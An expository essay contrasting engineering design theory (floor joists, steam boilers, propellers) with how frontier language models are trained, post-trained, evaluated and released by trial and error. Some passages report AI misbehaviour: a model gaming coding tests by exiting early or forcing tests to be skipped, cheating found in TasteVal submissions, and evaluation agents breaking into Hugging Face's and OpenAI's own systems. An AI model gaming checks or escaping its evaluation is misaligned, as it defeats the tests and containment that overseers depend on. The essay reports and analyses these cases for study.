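# Building AI without a design theory: development by trial and release

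## What a design theory is and how a language model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict text, then trained further to work as assistants and agents. The companies that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work largely by trial and release. They try changes to a model or its training, keep those that improve measured results, and release the model once tests show no unacceptable problem. Engineers in some older fields have a design theory, a body of knowledge that lets them work out before building which design will meet a stated requirement and by what margin. Frontier AI has nothing as complete, and people who study it disagree about how much this matters.

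### Sizing a floor joist on paper

A wooden floor joist is about the simplest case of a design theory at work. The University of Michigan's *Wood Joist Design*, an exercise for architecture students, sets the following problem. Joists span 15 feet, one every 19.2 inches, and must carry 30 pounds per square foot of people and furniture (the "live load") on top of 9 pounds per square foot of fixed weight. The building code allows the live load to bend a joist by at most 1/360 of its span, which comes to half an inch. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the sag at the middle is

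δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load on each inch of the beam, L is the span, E is the stiffness of the wood and I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. For a rectangle of width b and depth h, I = bh³/12, so depth counts for far more than width.

In the exercise, w is 4 pounds per inch, L is 180 inches and E is 1.2 million pounds per square inch. The student first tries a "2×8", which actually measures 1.5 by 7.25 inches. It is strong enough because the full load produces a bending stress of 1,603 pounds per square inch, below the 1,725 allowed for the wood. But the formula gives a sag of 0.96 inches, almost double the limit, so the floor would fail the code.

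A designer can also use the same formula to find the depth. For a sag of 0.50 inches and a width of 1.5 inches, the depth is 9.0 inches. ENERCALC's *Wood Beam Module* (2025), a worked example from a maker of structural software, gives the depth of the next standard size up, the 2×10, as 9.25 inches. The designer can work out that a 2×10 would sag 0.46 inches and pass before anyone cuts a board.

The builder had a specification (half an inch, under a stated load) and a way to calculate both how a design would behave and which design would give the required behaviour. Neither would be much use without a margin, because pieces of lumber from a single species can differ in strength by several hundred percent, according to *Lumber Stress Grades and Design Properties*, Kretschmann and Green's chapter in the US Forest Products Laboratory's handbook on wood. Graders therefore start from a strength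 that at least 95% of the pieces in a grade should exceed. For machine-graded lumber, they then divide by 2.1 to allow for ten years under load and for safety, so a near-minimum strength of 5,040 pounds per square inch becomes a design value of 2,400.

The design value for stiffness is less conservative, since it is the average for the grade. If the stiffness of these joists had a standard deviation of 11%, as in one common class of machine-graded lumber, a 2×10 one standard deviation below average would sag 0.52 inches, more than the limit allows. The floor would be slightly springy, but nobody would get hurt. The margin is large for strength, where a shortfall could make the floor collapse, and the builder knows the size of both margins.

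Finally, the theory includes its own limits. The equations for stress assume that the wood deforms in proportion to the force on it (Hooke's law), as Soltis notes in *Structural Analysis Equations*, in the same handbook. The formula for sag likewise applies only to wood that stays elastic, and it gives only the sag just after loading, though wooden beams go on sagging for years. To allow for this, designers using timber that is dry when installed customarily aim for an initial sag of about two-thirds of the long-term limit.

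Much of this knowledge came from testing. Laboratories measured the stiffness of softwood joists by bending boards, because no theory of wood predicts it. Soltis's formula for the shear strength of large beams is a curve fitted to test data. Every day or more often, mills that grade lumber by machine load samples to at least twice the design stress, and they shut down the grading line if a second sample confirms that too many boards fail. A field with a design theory still tests constantly, but the theory lets a builder work out which joist to order before building the floor.

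### From random numbers to an assistant

Language models belong to deep learning, the branch of AI based on training neural networks with many layers. Developers of any such system choose its architecture, data, task and learning rule, the four ingredients that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

The architecture is a long chain of simple mathematical operations that turns numbers representing some text into a prediction of what follows. Developers choose the chain's arrangement and size, while training sets its parameters, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that determine what the chain computes. Nobody knows how to pick good values for them, so training starts from random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. Developers also choose which text to collect for training,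 what to filter out and how much of each kind to use.

For the first and largest stage, pretraining, the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does this. Suppose the next word is "mat". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of −ln 0.1, about 2.3; at a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.7. The learning rule, gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters:

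new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters moves each one slightly in the direction that makes the right answer more likely. The multiplier η is the learning rate. It is one of several hyperparameters, which are settings that the developers choose and that do not change during training. Developers usually find good values for them by experiment.

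Pretraining repeats the prediction task trillions of times, and by the end it has set every parameter. Those parameters hold whatever the model has learned of grammar, chemistry or programming, and no developer wrote that knowledge in. In Quanta Magazine, Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds with no idea how the plant works.

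The comparison with gardeners is slightly unfair to developers, who can see far more. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the process is hidden. Researchers know the equation for every step and can record every parameter and every intermediate value. The obstacle is the complexity of the process, in which an enormous number of parameters interact with one another and with data too varied to summarise. An engineer can calculate a joist's sag from its load, its span and two numbers describing the wood, but even with a complete list of a language model's parameters, no one could say how it will answer a new question without running it.

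A pretrained model needs further training before it can work as an assistant. In an explainer from the University of New Mexico, two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B, receive the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed at work and wants to know what to do. The pretrained version treats the message as text to continue, because it has only learned to continue text. The version meant for users has also gone through post-training, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent.

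Developers choose the examples and design the reward. Timothy Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that these choices influence how the model trades off conflicting aims, such as avoiding harm and doing what the user asks. Training determines the rest, including what the model does in situations unlike any of the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage, known as post-training, and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

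To evaluate and release a trained model, developers choose which tests to run, what result would stop a release, who gets access, what standing instructions accompany every conversation and how to monitor use. These decisions don't change the model's parameters unless a bad result leads developers to train it further. After release, users bring situations that no one tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

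Developers therefore make choices at every stage, many of them careful ones, but they have no calculation that connects those choices to the behaviour they want. They cannot start from a tolerable rate of bad medical advice and calculate what training data would achieve it, and with what margin. They have to train the model and see how it behaves. Redoing the joist calculation takes a minute, but developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

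### Theory, explanation, formula and test

Arguments about whether AI has a theory often go wrong because people use "theory" for several kinds of knowledge and switch between them. It helps to distinguish four kinds.

| | What it supplies | Timber | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for design | Which design will meet a requirement, and with what margin | Solving the sag formula for depth | No general equivalent for behaviour |
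| Scientific explanation | Why a thing behaves as it does, or why a method works | How the structure of wood fibres makes wood stiff along the grain | Partial accounts of why large networks cope with data they have not seen |
| Fitted formula | A predicted number, from a regularity in past measurements | Shear strength of large beams | Scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power |
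| Test of the finished product | How this item performed under the test conditions | Loading sample boards to twice the design stress | Evaluations before release |

A field can have one of these without the others. Kepler fitted laws to the motions of the planets decades before Newton explained why they held, and their work involved no design of planets. Biology has deep explanations of heredity and natural selection, yet living things remain hard to predict and control, as Nguyen observes. He gives medicine as the opposite example, since doctors get dependable results from carefully tested treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand.

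The joist example shows that a design theory doesn't have to explain much. The sag formula depends on Hooke's law, which began as a summary of experiments with springs and other elastic bodies. Engineers used the formula long before physicists could derive the stiffness of a solid from the forces between its atoms. They could design with it because, within known limits, it reliably connected the quantity in the specification to quantities the builder could choose.

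Two common arguments look weaker in this light. Scaling laws most directly predict a model's loss, while a buyer's or regulator's requirements concern its behaviour, so the accuracy of those predictions does not show that AI already has a design theory. Builders had working beam formulas without knowing why wood is elastic, so our not understanding why a language model works does not settle whether anyone can engineer one properly. The critics' case has to rest on the first row of the table.

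A technology can start without a theory. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that inventors got aeroplanes into the air largely by trial and error, which then prompted much of aerodynamic theory. These examples don't show that a theory will arrive for AI, or that it will arrive before AI becomes dangerous.

### Where modern AI is rigorous

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more exact account of what AI lacks by dividing rigour into three kinds. Conceptual rigour is clarity about basic terms. Epistemic rigour turns findings into scientific knowledge, and he judges it by whether results are reproducible, predictable and explainable. Operational rigour is the ability to build and deploy systems that meet set standards, through testing, monitoring and robust design.

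Modern AI relies on operational rigour. Aeronautical engineers have it too, but their testing confirms that an aircraft behaves within limits that theory already describes. In AI, theory often neither constrains nor predicts how a system will behave or fail, so operational rigour, in Nguyen's words, "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it". He traces this to an unusually tight loop between measuring and improving. Once researchers have a score for some ability, they can train directly towards a higher one without a theory of why the score rises. Medicine lacks this loop because practical and ethical limits rule out such rapid iteration on patients.

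The epistemic side is weak, but some parts are weaker than others. Reproducibility is comparatively good, since researchers can share code, data and models, although two implementations of the same algorithm sometimes perform quite differently. Prediction is possible in a few cases. Besides scaling laws, Nguyen cites mathematical results on very wide networks that developers can use to work out how to adjust the learning rate as a model grows. Explanation is weakest. When a model behaves oddly, researchers often cannot tell whether the cause lies in single neurons, the way layers interact, the optimisation or the training data.

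The description "strong in operational rigour" also needs qualifying. Developers rely heavily on operational rigour, but it is far from complete. Models still make things up, users still find ways around safeguards, and Nguyen judges that methods for controlling behaviour have not kept pace with what models can do. There is also a gap in conceptual rigour, which matters to anyone trying to write a specification, because "helpful and harmless" is much more open to dispute than "no more than half an inch". One survey Nguyen cites collected some 70 definitions of intelligence.

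Earlier symbolic AI systems followed explicit rules, and their makers could trace every step, but the systems failed outside narrow settings. When the field moved to deep learning, it gave up much of its epistemic rigour and got systems that worked. Nguyen thinks the same trade-off may take AI a long way towards general intelligence. He does not think it will be enough for alignment, which means making systems act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Alignment, in his view, requires developers to know what a highly capable system will do outside the conditions they trained it in.

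Three views of the practice start from roughly these facts. The first is that trial and release is sound engineering, in which developers build, release in stages, and correct what goes wrong. The second is that it is unsafe, because testing cannot replace understanding once a single failure could do enormous harm. The third, which Simon and colleagues defend under the name "learning mechanics", is that a theory of deep learning is already forming and could in time replace much of the trial and error.

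## How developers choose changes and decide to release

Frontier companies publish little about how they develop a model, and most of what they do publish covers what worked. In a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Lewis Tunstall complains that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Tunstall works at Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, and he co-wrote the company's fuller record, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It follows the making of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. SmolLM3 is tiny by frontier standards, but the technical reports on larger open models describe much the same routine.

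### From small runs to the large one

Hugging Face's team considered changing its model's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier text to predict the next word. Each head normally stores its own numbers about every earlier word, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. In grouped-query attention, groups of heads share these numbers. No formula shows how sharing affects prediction quality, so the team ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *SmolLM3*, the new design matched the old one and needed much less memory. The team then used it in the main run, which trained on about 11 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the ablation.

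Developers choose hyperparameters in a similar way. In a sweep, they train the same small model several times with different values of a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, and keep the value that gives the lowest loss. They sometimes use a formula to adjust that value for the larger model.

All this takes a lot of computing. The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations, and Hugging Face reports that ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), about 58% as much as the 276,480 used for the main run. Headline costs usually leave out this experimental work. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of its model's official training at about $5.6 million and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and ablations.

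A change can spread through the whole field on evidence of this kind. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tried out alternatives to the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every word separately. The standard block computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁)W₂

where x is the list of numbers that represents a word, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters. One of the alternatives in Shazeer's paper, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, was

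FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Swish is a smooth relative of max(0, ·), and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This version, called SwiGLU, needs a third table, so Shazeer made all three narrower to keep the parameter count and amount of computation the same. After pretraining, the loss on text the model had not seen was 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the standard block. He did not explain why the new blocks worked, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

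Later developers built SwiGLU into Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-V3, SmolLM3 and many others. The experiment behind it was a sound, controlled comparison at equal compute, and years of use have since borne out the result. But designers could not tell from the result what to try next or under what conditions the advantage would disappear.

Some choices do well in small tests and then fail in bigger ones. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had found that Muon, an alternative to the usual learning rule, trained small models more efficiently. In a test on a model with 53 billion parameters, the scores that determine how much weight the model gives one word when processing another rose above 1,000, which can destabilise training. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report, describes a rule that fixed this by shrinking the relevant parameters whenever a score exceeded 100. With the rule in place,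 Moonshot trained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. The report also suggests why Muon is prone to the problem, but the team looked for a reason only after the scores had risen.

About a trillion tokens into SmolLM3's main training run, the loss was falling normally, but the model was doing worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team worked through the differences between the two runs and found that chips sharing the work of a layer had all started from the same random seed. As a result, parts of the model that should have begun with different random numbers began with identical ones. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch. Having an older model to compare with helped them find the problem, which a theory of architecture wouldn't have done.

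Teams also make changes while a training run continues. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it changed the data mix partway through pretraining, for example by adding more mathematical text. It also counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to faulty hardware. Much of what looks like improvisation in these accounts is a response to the ordinary problems of running thousands of chips at once, and any large engineering project would have similar problems.

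The large run is still risky. A team can recover from a hundred failed small runs but perhaps only one failed large one, so the playbook recommends a conservative approach of starting from an architecture that others have already trained successfully and adopting a change only after an ablation supports it. This reduces the risk, but it also means that a new model inherits most of its design from older ones, including choices that nobody has explained.

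### Post-training, one failure at a time

A round of post-training costs far less than pretraining, so developers can try something, look at the outputs and try again. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds. In the early rounds, the team noticed too many emojis and exclamation marks in its training examples, and wrote rules to remove or edit those examples. To stop the model apologising too much, the team searched the examples for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted how often they appeared.

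DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. The model became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company began training the next version with some readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

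Much of post-training now takes place in reinforcement-learning environments, each made up of a practice task, tools for attempting it and a program that scores each attempt. For coding tasks, the scoring program often runs tests on the model's code. Training makes any behavior that scores well more frequent, including tricks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a training run in which a model found two tricks that worked in all its coding environments. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the testing software to skip them. A developer who has seen such a trick can rewrite the scoring program to reject it, but the model may then find another during training.

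Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) spent about 30 hours designing and building each task in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then people and AI systems tried to break it. They still needed an AI auditor to look for cheating in every run, and they checked by hand each submission it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data that every task reserved for checking results. The precautions seem to have worked fairly well, since the auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four current frontier models. But nobody could have calculated beforehand that the tasks would resist cheating, and the evidence that they do is that people and AI systems looked for loopholes and found few after the repairs.

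Patching is normal in software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty line and change it. In post-training, developers patch a model's behaviour indirectly, by adding examples or changing the reward, and this can change other behaviour.

### Who decides on release, and by what rule

The leading companies publish rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI, whose rules are among the most detailed, set them out for regulators in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It concerns severe harm, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

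OpenAI describes tiers of ability for each danger. In cyber offence, a Tier 1 model gives an attacker roughly the help available from public sources, and perhaps some technical assistance with known methods. One way to reach Tier 3 is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Before release, OpenAI runs tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier. The tests are proxies, and OpenAI treats the ability they reveal as a lower bound because users may later get more out of the model with better tools or prompts. It can also ask experts to probe further. It then decides the tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

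OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older set of rules, sets out what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It uses two levels, High and Critical. Models at either level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and Critical models must also have them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail.

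In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. An unreleased model, Astra, then showed signs of Critical ability in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first, and set out stronger safeguards for release. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a further version that "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

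The July shutdown and restrictions sharply reduced the computing used for reinforcement learning, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). But restricting one model can shift trials to another. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

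In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the controls to a model's whole life, dividing it into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Earlier rules concentrated on what outsiders might do with a released model, while these controls also cover what a model might do during training.

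The company has also begun to use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and regulators of some hazardous industries already require them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expressed doubt that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Developers of language models have no calculated safety margins to cite, so their safety cases have to rely mainly on tests, containment and monitoring. Writing a safety case at least forces developers to state their assumptions, which outsiders can challenge.

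"Ship what seems safe" is therefore a partly fair description of these rules. No one at OpenAI can calculate the probability that a safeguard will fail the way an engineer can calculate a joist's safety margin, and neither "sufficiently minimize" nor "acceptable" is defined numerically. The people who make the final decision run the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory, and the company expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. These frameworks also set no standard for everyday reliability, so a model that gives poor medical advice a little too often could stay below every threshold for severe harm.

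The rules for release require developers to do more than wait to see whether anything looks wrong. OpenAI sets its thresholds before it tests a model and can treat a model as dangerous on suspicion alone. In September it abandoned a release. Other institutions also have some influence. The US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations a role in assessing its models and safeguards (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

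OpenAI's rules are a poor guide to what every developer does. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Handing the trials to machines

Developers increasingly let AI agents run the trials. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had more computing power than before. People still set priorities and decide what to scale up, pause or release.

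The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As The Rundown AI points out in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Results varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

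The same interviews give a rough picture of where the ideas come from. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though he notes that some colleagues disagree. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical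 rate. It judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a controlled comparison on a narrower skill. In TasteVal, a person or model plays a "researcher" who designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, which separates judgment from programming. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

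The main measure, the multiplier, compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way and has doubled every 14.6 months.

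They are also weak at telling real improvements from chance, which matters for any method that keeps the changes that score well. Two runs of the same experiment with different random seeds give slightly different scores. The strongest human researchers measured that variation first, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

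Each task also has a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most of the experts had combined published methods, as is usual in trial and error.

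Cheaper trials could weaken developers' incentive to understand why a change works. A developer who can have a hundred agents work overnight to raise a score has less reason to ask why it went up. An explanation is useful to an engineer partly because it prevents failed attempts. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so an explanation would have to prevent about thirty times as many failed attempts to save the same money.

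The same figures also give a reason to want better predictions of experiments' results. Forty hours of chip time, at the benchmark's assumed price of $2.50 an hour, cost $100. That is about 1% of the bill for an expert's attempt but more than a third of the bill for Opus 5.5's. Once the experimenter is cheap, most of the remaining savings would have to come from computing. A single experiment at a frontier company can occupy thousands of chips, so a reliable way to predict its outcome would still be worth a great deal. The main training run is much too expensive to repeat until it works.

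However, such predictions might not require a theory. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. The best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess (the score will be the same as last time) and the limit set by random variation. A company could use such a model to skip unpromising experiments even if nobody could explain its forecasts. That would make trial and error more efficient without helping developers explain why a method works.

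OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also do alignment research. Experiments that are easy to run are as useful for testing an explanation as for raising a score, but people still decide which of the two to use them for. In the company's records from August, high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

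## The case for building first and correcting errors

Defenders of trial and release, who seldom claim to have a design theory, argue that working machines have usually come before the theories that explain them, and that errors are acceptable if someone catches them in time.

### The "alchemy" dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi complained that machine learning had become "alchemy". He said researchers had a growing stock of tricks that worked but little idea why.

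Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions almost always precede theory. His examples included the steam engine and the aeroplane, which Simon and colleagues also cite, as well as the telescope, which came before optics, and the computer, which came before computer science. He argued that this happens because theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He wrote that blaming engineers for the delay was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", two physicists who later helped to explain heat and energy.

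LeCun also gave an example from his own field. For more than ten years, the machine-learning community abandoned neural networks in favor of methods that came with proofs. Neural networks worked well on many problems, but nobody could prove that training one would converge on a good solution. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light despite knowing they are somewhere else. The episode supports him better than the list of inventions does, because a preference for theory held back something that worked. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on Windows on Theory, a theoretical computer scientist replied that people who want to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, do well to start where the light is good and extend it from there.

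Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, conceded that alchemical methods speed researchers up and fix immediate problems, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that researchers could use to pass on what they knew. Newcomers saw whole working models but had no small building blocks to learn from.

Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, of the sort a physicist runs to isolate a cause. They objected to "trying things until they work". In one of their examples, researchers adjust a model's architecture until standard gradient descent trains it well. If someone then switches to a learning rule that reduces the training error faster, the model may do worse on new data, because its architecture was adjusted to suit the old one. A researcher who only compares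 scores will conclude that the new rule is bad, when the problem is that the rule and the architecture don't suit each other.

Another of their examples was a training run that failed after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague later traced the failure to an ordinary bug. The rounding had changed one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. The correction weakened their talk somewhat, and it also shows how quickly a puzzling failure can be explained once somebody looks for the cause.

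LeCun and Rahimi disagreed about less than the word "alchemy" suggested. Both wanted better understanding without a halt to invention in the meantime. They weren't arguing about danger, since in 2017 a trick that failed for no known reason mostly just wasted a researcher's time. Anyone who uses LeCun's history to defend releasing powerful systems that nobody fully understands is making a larger claim, and has to look at what happened in older industries between an invention and the theory that explained it.

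### Boilers, aeroplanes and medicines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. That year, the US House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, whose boilers had begun to explode. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that the resolution failed because members ran out of time and had virtually no information about engines or boilers. By 1838 such explosions had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, a history of the law Congress passed that year.

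Thermodynamics would not have saved them. It explains how much work an engine can get out of heat, whereas a boiler bursts because the stress in its shell exceeds the strength of the metal. For a thin cylinder,

stress = pr/t

where p is the pressure of the steam, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the plate. At 100 pounds per square inch, a boiler with a radius of 20 inches and quarter-inch plate has a stress of 8,000 pounds per square inch, a small fraction of what good wrought iron can bear. Boilers burst anyway, because plates corroded, overheated when the water ran low or had flaws from the start. Engineers needed to know how much strength such conditions took away, and somebody had to run tests to find out.

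The Franklin Institute, an association of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors, investigated steam boiler explosions in the first technical study that the federal government funded. Congress followed its 1838 law with a stronger one in 1852, which required boiler tests, safety valves and licensing, according to the New England Historical Society. The second law also set up an inspection service and introduced new safety devices. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, traces the failure of one such device, the Evans safety guard, and the revolt of working engineers against it.

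The evidence that regulation ended the explosions is mixed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* analysed new data on explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, and found that the 1852 law dramatically reduced explosions at first but the 1838 law did not. Boilers had also been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and federal research may have done more good than federal rules.

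This history gives some support to trial and error. Catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, and *Learning from Ignorance* (Safety in Engineering, 2022) records that for many decades the improvement came largely from people learning from accidents. But 28 years passed between the first discussion in Congress and a law that worked, and the passengers who died in the meantime had little say in the process. Society could tolerate it, to the extent that it did, because each explosion wrecked one boat, was impossible to overlook, and left wreckage that investigators could examine.

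LeCun's example of the aeroplane is less clear-cut. In 1901 Orville and Wilbur Wright measured the lift of small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and used the figures to design their later machines. They had no good theory of why a wing lifts, but they did a fair amount of calculation before they flew.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, describes how the next generation worked in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University, because no theory was accurate enough for designing them. They varied the shape systematically and measured each version over a range of conditions. Propellers of the same shape behave much alike, whatever their size, when the ratio

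V/(nD)

is the same. Here V is the speed of the aircraft, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter of the propeller. A designer could therefore take measurements from a small model and work out which full-sized propeller would suit a new aeroplane.

This method, which Vincenti calls parameter variation, resembles the sweeps and ablations of AI developers. But it produced measurements that let designers choose a propeller in advance. Those measurements are a design theory for practical purposes, even though they explain little. Durand and Lesley produced them by mapping how performance varied with shape and by knowing how to scale results from small models to large propellers, whereas a developer who keeps a change because the score went up has learned much less.

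Vincenti also describes how engineers learned to specify an aeroplane that pilots would find safe and pleasant to fly. Around 1918 they could hardly say what that meant. By the early 1940s, after years of work with test pilots, they had measurable requirements, such as how hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick for a given acceleration. Aviation took about 25 years to solve this problem, and AI developers have a similar one with "helpful and harmless". Most of the risk in those years fell on pilots who knew the dangers. Each crash killed few people, and from 1926 the US government certified aircraft and licensed pilots.

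Medicine comes closer to present practice in AI. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. US regulators approved it in 1970, and researchers still argue about how it works. Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug is effective, but not to explain why.

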